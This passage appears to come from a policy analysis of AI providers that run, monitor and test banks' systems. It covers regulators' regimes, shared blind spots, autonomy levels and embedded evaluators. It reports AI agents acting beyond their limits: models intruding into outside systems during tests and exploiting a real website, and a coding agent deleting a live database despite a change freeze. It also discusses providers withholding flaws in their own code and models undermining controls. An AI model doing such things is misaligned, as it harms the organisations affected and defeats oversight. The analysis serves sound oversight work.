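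The regulators' detailed rules require a designated supplier to conduct its business with integrity. This might cover an executive who orders staff to hide a critical flaw, but probably not a conveniently narrow test or a lenient severity rating, which the supplier could defend as a matter of judgement.

The nine designations also leave a gap in oversight when banks rent Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The UK regulators oversee the company that runs the servers, but not Anthropic, which trained the model. The regime clearly applies if a data centre floods, but if a new version of the model begins to miss access errors, the cloud company can truthfully report that its service is working as promised.

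Designating Anthropic or OpenAI would close part of this gap. The company would have to report serious incidents directly to regulators and plan for changes, possibly including a new model, to the services that banks rely on. Regulators might still not have heard about Anthropic's intrusions into other companies' systems, because those happened during tests and not in a service to banks.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what AI would do to finance. The regime's rules had been in force for a year by then, and the Treasury had not designated any companies. It has since made designations fairly quickly, but has not yet designated the companies that develop most of the models in question.

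### The EU asks about both problems

DORA, the EU law with the rules on testers, also has rules for suppliers. In November 2025 the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, designated 19 companies as critical suppliers. The list is broader than the UK's first four designations. It includes the same cloud groups, the software company SAP, consultancies such as Accenture and Capgemini, telephone companies and the data supplier Bloomberg, but no specialist AI developer.

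That could change, because DORA's criteria for designation don't exclude AI developers. They include how many important financial firms rely on a supplier, whether they use it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. An AI company that ran several large banks' ledgers, which the banks can't operate without, would score highly on all three. One that only tested the banks' software might not, since a bank can go a month without a test.

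European supervisors can investigate a designated company, inspect its premises and recommend changes. They can fine the company for refusing to cooperate with an investigation, but they enforce their recommendations mainly through its customers. As a last resort, a national supervisor can order banks to suspend or stop using the company's service.

The DORA provisions most relevant to one provider doing all three jobs apply to the bank. Before a bank signs a contract for a critical function, it must consider whether it would have several such contracts with the same supplier or with closely connected ones. It must weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as a different supplier. It must also identify any conflicts of interest the contract could cause. A bank that already used a provider's AI to run its systems and was about to buy the same provider's AI to test them would therefore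 have to consider both its reliance on that provider and any conflicts of interest.

These duties govern what a bank must consider but leave the decision to the bank. The bank could note that the provider would test its own product, conclude that the product is good enough to justify this, and sign the contract. A supervisor could challenge a careless assessment but couldn't object merely because the bank had chosen a single provider.

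DORA also requires every bank to keep a register of its technology contracts that shows which functions each one supports. The European authorities used these registers to choose the 19 companies. A supervisor could also search them for suppliers that both run a bank's payments and test its security. The search would miss some cases, because if the bank's security firm uses Claude without disclosing it, the register may list only the security firm. It could also return two contracts with one AI company that involve different models.

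### Singapore expects banks to test for themselves

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has concentrated on how banks use AI. In December 2024 it published good practices from a review of banks, including some for AI from outside suppliers. Some banks ran extra tests of their own because suppliers disclosed too little about how their models worked. They also negotiated rights to audit suppliers and prepared for a model to fail, behave unexpectedly or lose its supplier's support.

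The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed AI guidelines for all financial institutions in November 2025. Unlike the American guidance of April 2026, the proposal expressly covers generative AI and agents. Firms would list their uses of AI and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it.

The Singaporean practice of extra testing comes closest to addressing untrustworthy verdicts, because banks do it on the assumption that a supplier's word isn't enough. But if a bank runs the extra tests with a security product built on the same provider's model, it may accidentally defeat their purpose by getting the supplier's opinion a second time.

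Two invented events show how the regimes differ. In both, one provider does all three jobs at a bank.

| Regime | The provider's service stops for three days | The provider leaves out five flaws in its own agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| US framework of November 2026 | Examiners can ask about backups and recovery, but the framework gives them nothing to enforce | Examiners can ask how independent the test was, with the same limit |
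| UK critical third party regime | Regulators can deal with the provider directly if the Treasury has designated it | Probably out of reach, unless the omission was dishonest or made a service less resilient |
| EU's DORA | The bank needs an exit plan, and supervisors can investigate the provider if they have designated it | The bank should have considered the conflict before it signed |
| MAS's papers | The bank should have a contingency plan | The bank's own tests might find some of the flaws |

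Financial supervisors are better equipped to deal with an AI supplier's outages than with problems in its assessments of a bank's work. This is partly because they learned from cloud computing, where the main question is whether the supplier delivers the service. Cloud companies seldom have to assess a bank's own work.

### How supervisors responded to Mythos

Anthropic's unveiling of Mythos Preview in April 2026 prompted supervisors to act before they had settled rules. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting about the model. According to anonymous accounts from that month, officials also encouraged the banks to use it to test their own systems.

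This was reasonable. Attackers would eventually have models with similar skills, and a bank's flaws would remain whether or not it looked for them. No other company offered outside customers a comparable model at the time, so advice to spread the work across several providers would have led banks to use weaker testers.

However, this encouragement steered the largest banks towards one company for security testing when several of them were already using its models for other work. It also put supervisors in a position that would count as an advocacy threat under the accountants' code. An official who has urged a bank to use a provider's tester may be slower to conclude later that the bank relies too much on that provider.

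By May the OCC was warning that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Its half-yearly risk report, summarised in Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026), also noted that banks could use AI to defend themselves and to support risk management and monitoring. A bank that used the most capable provider for both purposes would have given it two of the three jobs of testing, monitoring and running the bank's systems.

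European supervisors put more weight on recovery. Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks in October to improve their recovery plans. A senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banking and markets within six months. The account relies on unnamed sources, but several described the same concerns.

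Unlike any test, a recovery plan helps whatever the cause of the failure. If a bank can restore yesterday's ledger from a clean copy, it matters less whether the provider hid a flaw, shared a blind spot with its own tester or went offline. But the plan mustn't depend on the provider's agents to rebuild the ledger, and the bank still has to notice that something is wrong, because small wrong payments could contaminate months of backups before anyone does.

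In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced models. According to Anand and colleagues, they asked whether banks use Chinese technology, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The question about Chinese technology could also affect banks' access to independent checks, because some of the best openly available models are Chinese. A bank that wanted one as a second opinion on an American provider might hesitate if its supervisor seemed to disapprove.

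### When a government cuts off a supplier

Most plans for concentration risk assume a technical fault that lasts hours or days. Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department showed that a political decision can threaten a supplier's whole business. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

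Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, arguing that the law covered only the use of Claude in work on defence contracts. The difference matters to banks because some have military contracts. Citi, which has long issued the department's travel cards, would have had to stop using Claude entirely under Hegseth's reading, but only for that work under Anthropic's.

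The broad cut-off didn't happen at the large banks. Lichtenberg later listed Citi and Goldman among the firms with Claude in production. Within about six weeks of Hegseth's announcement, other officials in the same government were urging banks to test themselves with Anthropic's newest model. The episode is evidence that such a threat can appear suddenly, but not that any bank has lost its supplier for all three jobs this way.

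A legal ban would be worse than an outage in several respects. It would have no obvious end date, and it would cover all of the provider's models, so a bank couldn't get around it by switching from Mythos to Claude Opus or by buying the same models through Amazon's cloud. The bank might lose access to findings and logs stored on the provider's systems, just when it needed to know which flaws were still unfixed.

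The bank's position would depend on what else it had lost. If only the operator stopped, staff could match trades by hand while the monitor checked for the many mistakes they would make in the first week. If the operator, monitor and tester all stopped, tired staff would be doing that work without the monitor. Programmers would be rushing to write software to replace the agents, and the tester could not examine it. The bank would have to slow its payments or send them with fewer checks.

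Using separate providers makes interruptions more common but much less severe. If each provider has a 2% chance each year of a sudden and lasting cut-off, a bank that relies on one provider has a 2% chance of losing testing, monitoring and operation together. With three providers whose risks are unrelated, it has a 5.9% chance (1 − 0.98³) of losing at least one of these services, but only about a 1 in 125,000 chance (0.02³) of losing all three in the same year. The real chance of losing all three is higher, because a war, a new law or a failure at a shared cloud company could affect several providers at once, but it would still be far lower than with one provider.

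For a bank with a small technology team, three times as many contracts and nearly three times as many interruptions may outweigh the benefits. It might do better with one main provider and a second that it has already approved, connected and tried out on real work.

### Are the existing principles enough?

Some experienced people think supervisors need few new rules. Patrick Harker, who used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Bank trade groups also look to a law already in force, the Bank Service Company Act. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) lists it among its longer-term considerations as a tool for holding vendors accountable, and also calls for regulators to support standards-setting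 and certification.

The case for relying on principles is fairly strong. A bank has to operate safely and take responsibility for its suppliers, whether they provide vault doors or language models. Detailed rules about AI would also go out of date quickly. A rule written in April 2026 that assumed only one company had a Mythos-level model would have needed rewriting by the summer, when OpenAI's models showed similar skill.

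American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* reduces the principles to knowing what the risk is, where the output goes and who is accountable. These principles are more useful than they might seem, because a compliance officer who traced the operator's output would find that it goes to a monitor, and might well ask what model the monitor runs on.

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker article on the April guidance, makes the opposing case. It agrees that the old framework didn't suit language models, but argues that removing it without a replacement is dangerous, because banks would still be asked how they test and challenge their AI, with little idea of what would count as a good answer. The November framework has since given national banks a much better idea of what they will be asked, but they still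 don't know what would count as a good answer.

The principles are probably sufficient for concentration risk, because supervisors have dealt with dependence on suppliers for decades and banks can rehearse an outage. They also cover conflicts of interest in substance, since examiners don't need a new principle to see why a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own product. The main thing American examiners lack in dealing with these conflicts is the backing to insist on a change before money is lost.

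The principles address correlated failure least well. A bank could satisfy all of them, as it could the rules on testers, with a tester that misses the same errors as the operator. An examiner would find this out only by asking which model the tester runs on or by measuring which errors it misses.

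## How a customer can restore an independent check, and what that costs

A bank that discovers its tester and operator share blind spots may still have good reasons to stay with one provider. The main one is that the provider's tester may be better than any other, as Mythos Preview was in April 2026. One provider can also repair flaws faster, because the model that found a flaw already has the code and a working attack, so it can draft a patch in minutes. Another supplier's staff would first need access, an explanation and a copy of the attack, and criminals may find the same flaw in the meantime.

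Each extra supplier also learns some of the bank's secrets, and attackers target specialist testers. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, disclosed that in March thieves stole one of its API keys (passwords that let software use a model) and ran up a substantial bill. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

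Outside testers can also cause accidents. OpenAI describes a misconfigured test that let its models reach the internet, where one of them exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Irregular, which investigated the case, had also built the tests in which the similar incidents with Claude occurred.

### Two arguments for relying on AI

theCUBE Research's *Frontier Models as Enterprise Control Systems* argues that only a frontier model, one of the most advanced models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can control the risks that frontier models create. An attacker can use such a model to combine small gaps in software, procedures and policies, and to write a convincing excuse for each step. Fixed rules have too little context to recognise the pattern. theCUBE, a technology analyst firm, presents this as a thesis and gives no measurements to support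 it.

Even so, the firm rates using one model for everything "Not Sufficient", because the same system would make decisions, explain them and judge whether they complied with the rules. It proposes a second frontier model that checks the first. The action goes ahead if the two models agree, and otherwise waits or goes to a person. In high-risk cases, the second model can block the action until a person steps in.

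The proposal doesn't require the two models to come from different suppliers. The checker also reads the first model's reasoning along with the evidence, so it could accept a persuasive mistake.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that coding agents have made routine human review of code unnecessary. It too is a position paper with no new experiment, written by a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm. It cites research at Microsoft that found reviewers seldom catch deep logic errors. When an agent produces hundreds of lines, a reviewer tends to approve them because they look right and the tests pass. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, so the queue grows and each review gets less attention.

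This is a serious objection to the common remedy of having a person sign everything off, but it doesn't support using a single supplier. Monperrus accepts that a model may miss the kinds of flaw it tends to write, and recommends using several independent agents, possibly on different models, that must all agree. Monperrus also keeps human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable, and a bank's payment software falls into both categories.

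The case for one supplier is therefore good when its tester is better than any other, and it weakens as rivals catch up. Even while that tester is the best, the bank can keep it and add other kinds of checks.

### What each remedy restores

In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, two simultaneous withdrawals from one account both passed the balance check. The table shows how five remedies would address that flaw and the two general problems.

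| Remedy | Biased reporting by the provider | Shared blind spots | The double withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second provider's model | Good protection for whatever it retests | Partial protection | Finds it if it tries two withdrawals at once |
| Deterministic tools | Good protection if the bank runs them | Good protection for the faults they cover | Find it if someone has written a suitable test |
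| Formal proof | Good protection for the property it covers | Good protection for the property it covers | Rules it out if the property includes simultaneous withdrawals |
| A person who judges before seeing the AI's verdict | Good protection if the bank employs that person | Depends on the person | An engineer who has met such bugs may well spot it |
| Separate credentials, logs and power to halt | Preserve evidence | Don't help to find errors | Limit the loss |

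The obvious remedy is to have a second provider's model do the checking, and Ghanem treats some difference between the model that writes code and the model that checks it as a minimum requirement. But a model from another company may make the same errors. Ghanem cites an analysis of some 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and that every model made broadly the same errors. A second supplier may also rely on the first provider's model. Goldman's programming agent came from Cognition, but the bank ran it with Claude.

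Somebody also has to settle disagreements between the models. If two models each wrongly reject 5% of sound patches and their errors are unrelated, a bank that requires both to approve will hold up nearly 10% of sound patches. The bank can reduce the risk to its secrets by running an openly available model on its own machines, though that model may be worse at testing.

Deterministic tools detect only the kinds of fault they are built to detect. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and checks for crashes. If the program shows one client another client's balance without crashing, the fuzzer reports nothing.

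A formal proof shows mathematically that a program has a stated property in every case. For the payment system, the property could be that no combination of withdrawals, in any order or at the same moment, takes out more than the account holds. The provider's own model can write this proof, because a proof checker verifies every step by fixed rules. People then only have to read the property and the assumptions.

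Those still need care. Ghanem's example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Its developers proved that it meets its specification, but they stated that the proof depends on assumptions about the hardware, the start-up code and the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions. The wrong payment limit from the earlier example would also pass a proof.

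Human reviewers can question the limit itself, but they easily lose their independence. In an experiment that Ghanem cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more confident that it was secure. Other research found that both experts and novices stop checking automation that is usually right, and that training doesn't fix this.

The bank can restore an independent check by having reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the model's. Research on decision aids supports this, but Ghanem presents its benefit for software checks as an untested hypothesis. The bank can also insert known faults to see whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer who has approved 500 decisions in a row from a model that errs 2% of the time has probably approved about ten errors.

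Separate credentials, logs and a power to halt matter when the other checks have failed, though they don't make anyone better at finding flaws. During a publicised trial in 2025, a coding agent ignored its user's declared freeze on changes and deleted a live database, but a stored snapshot saved the data.

Ghanem argues that an attacker who has corrupted a shared model has also corrupted every check that runs on it, so stopping the system from outside is the only control that still works. A simple program can trigger the stop, for instance when an hour's payments exceed a fixed total, but a named person should choose that total. The bank also needs to practise stopping the system. If it takes 20 minutes to stop a system that sends 3,000 payments a minute, 60,000 payments will go out before it stops.

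### How much a model may do alone

A bank can't apply every remedy to every action, so it needs a way to decide which actions people must approve. Ghanem proposes five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the model does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Supplies information at most | Perform the task |
| L1, advisory | Proposes an action | Decide and act, using other evidence as well |
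| L2, approved | Prepares an action and carries it out after approval | Approve each action, having first formed their own view |
| L3, bounded | Acts alone within limits | Set the limits in advance, watch, stop it if necessary and audit a sample |
| L4, full | Acts alone | Hear about it afterwards, if at all |

Five criteria determine the highest level that an action may have:

- Consequence is how much harm a wrong action would do.
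- Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it. Ghanem considers this the most important criterion, because undoing an error turns it into a mere expense.
- Time-criticality is whether the decision has to come sooner than a competent person could review it.
- Verifiability is whether an independent check exists for the point at issue. A deterministic tool or a proof is best. Another model counts only if its measured coincident-failure ratio is acceptably close to 1.
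- Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can influence what the model reads, or whether the action would alter the models and checks themselves.

An action qualifies for L4 only if it would do little harm, the system can undo it automatically, an independent check exists and attackers have little influence over it. An action that fails one of these conditions can still qualify for L3. So can an action that is too urgent for human review, if it is reversible or easy to verify. An action that is dangerous or hard to undo is limited to L2 if there is time for a proper review. An action is limited to L1 if nobody can check the result independently and the action is either dangerous or exposed to attackers.

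Ghanem wants people always to make certain decisions, such as changing the specification, widening the model's limits, replacing a model, switching off a control or accepting a remaining risk. Ghanem also wants the person who answers for all this to be independent of the team that builds or runs the models.

The framework rests on argument and has not been tested. It leaves each organisation to define "high" and "low", so a bank keen to automate could call almost anything reversible.

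### One patch to a payment system

Suppose the provider's tester does find the double withdrawal. It writes a patch that locks an account until the first withdrawal has finished, and asks to install it on the payment system, which the provider's agents also run. The patch is probably right, but it could keep customers from their money if the lock stays on after a withdrawal fails.

Ghanem's examples and criteria suggest the following division of the work.

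| Step | Highest level | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a sealed-off copy of the payment system | L3 | The bank's head of security testing, who sets the limits in advance |
| Confirm the flaw and rate its severity | L1 | A security tester from the bank or an outside firm, who reruns the attack |
| Add the patch to the payment code | L2 | A payments engineer who didn't work on the original change |
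| Run automated tests on the patched copy | L4 | Nobody approves each test, but the results go to the release manager |
| Install the patch | L2 | The release manager |
| Close the finding and accept any remaining risk | People only | The executive responsible for payments, on the security tester's advice |

The provider's staff can answer questions at every step, but they approve none of them.

The payments engineer reads the code and the description of the flaw, then writes down how to repair it before opening the patch. If the engineer also decides to lock the account, that agreement is some evidence that the repair is right. It would be much weaker evidence if the engineer had seen the model's explanation first.

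The automated tests should include the original attack and variations on it, such as three withdrawals at once or a withdrawal combined with a transfer. A second provider's model can suggest more variations. The tests can check by arithmetic whether the account paid out more than it held, so no model has to judge the results.

A bank should be stricter than Ghanem, who would let a model install such a patch by itself, at L3, if the bank had automated tests with fixed rules and software that could automatically restore the old version. Restoring the old code takes seconds, but it doesn't bring back money that has already left. The release manager should approve the installation, hold the credential needed to install the patch, and try it on perhaps 1% of accounts first. A duty manager in payments needs separate authority to stop the system.

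Sometimes there isn't time for any of this. If thieves are already using the flaw at three in the morning, the bank can rely on a limit that the payments executive approved months earlier. For example, for up to two hours, the agent may refuse a second withdrawal made within five seconds of the first from the same account. This will annoy a few customers, but it is easy to reverse, and the patch can wait until staff have reviewed it.

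The model might also add a lower daily withdrawal limit to the patch as a precaution. That may be sensible, but it changes what the system is supposed to do, so the payments executive must decide on it separately.

### Terms to ask for in the contract

Several of these steps depend on information that only the provider has. A customer should ask for terms such as these, in addition to the usual ones on storage, subcontractors and breaches:

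- The provider delivers all raw findings, together with the demonstration attacks.
- The provider names the model behind each product and gives notice, perhaps 30 days, before replacing it. The customer can then repeat its planted-flaw test while the old model is still available.
- The provider doesn't train on the customer's flaws, reuse them for other purposes or keep them beyond an agreed date. The parties can make an exception for flaws in open-source code, whose maintainers need to know.
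- The customer may hire anyone, including a rival provider, to repeat a test, and may show that tester the original output.
- If the provider withholds anything, it discloses the fact and explains how the omission affects its conclusions.

The limit on training also keeps the bank's planted flaws out of later models.

Raw findings help only if someone at the bank reads them, and they can't include a flaw that the model missed or withheld. The right to outside retesting is therefore the most valuable term on the list. A small bank may have too little bargaining power to get it from an AI company, but it could ask its core technology supplier to negotiate for all of the supplier's customers.

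### What the extra checks cost

The computing needed for a second test can be cheap. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems worked without human help on software with 63 planted flaws. Ghanem reports that they found 54 and produced accepted patches for 68% of those. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. The average cost was about $152 per task.

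At that price, a bank that retested 100 important changes each month would spend roughly $15,000 a month. This estimate is rough because a contest task may be easier or harder than a change to a bank's software. It also leaves out the staff who would vet the second supplier, connect it to the bank's systems and sort through its reports. They would probably cost more than the computing.

Having people review everything is expensive. Monperrus cites research showing that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on code review, and that changes often wait more than a day to be reviewed. At a bank with 500 developers, that review time equals 50 to 75 full-time jobs.

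Carefully reviewing only a few changes takes far less time. If 100 of the bank's 2,000 monthly changes affect payments or access rights, and an engineer spends two hours on each, the reviews take 200 hours a month, a little more than one full-time job. The bank could more than recover that time by giving up some routine reviews, as Monperrus recommends. The two papers disagree about the value of human review in general, but they are compatible on this point.

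A customer has to measure independence again each time it changes models. A bank that moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, then to 5.1 and 5.2, would have had to repeat the planted-flaw test three times in 2026 just for the model it uses as a tester. Each repeat also needs new flaws, since the old ones may leak.

### Outsiders inside the AI companies

A bank might hope to save some of this money because outsiders now examine the providers themselves. OpenAI says outside assessors protect against "self-confirmation", and a bank wants a second tester for the same reason.

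In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for such evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they assess.

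Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it could have vetoed the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It can still remove sensitive information in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company soon used this right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the gaps, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't judge it for themselves.

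OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks of access and accept no payment. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

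Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six from Apollo that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. By early December it was already unclear whether the team could reach a definitive finding, because OpenAI had limited its access, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

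An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any US state. Auditors will have something to audit only if developers make testable claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that they mostly don't, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Bank examiners, by contrast, can work from ledgers and long-established accounting rules.

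A bank learns very little about its own systems from these checks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the first assessments, which limits them to models "during training and internal use". A customer's results also depend on the software around the model, which OpenAI notes can change how the model uses tools and recovers from mistakes. Two banks could buy the same monitor and get very different protection because one lets it read raw payment records and the other gives it only the operator's summaries, and an assessor inside the provider would not see that difference.

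The assessors can still help with hidden flaws, which a bank is unlikely to find from outside. METR is due to examine OpenAI's largest training run of one type, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. If METR found that a model had learned to explain away failed tests, every customer using it as a tester would benefit from knowing.

A customer with one provider might ask, more specifically, whether the product treats flaws differently when the provider's own agent wrote the code. OpenAI's announced focus doesn't include this question, but an assessor with access to the product's settings and raw results could investigate it. A large bank could ask its provider to commission that work and let the assessor send the answer directly to customers.
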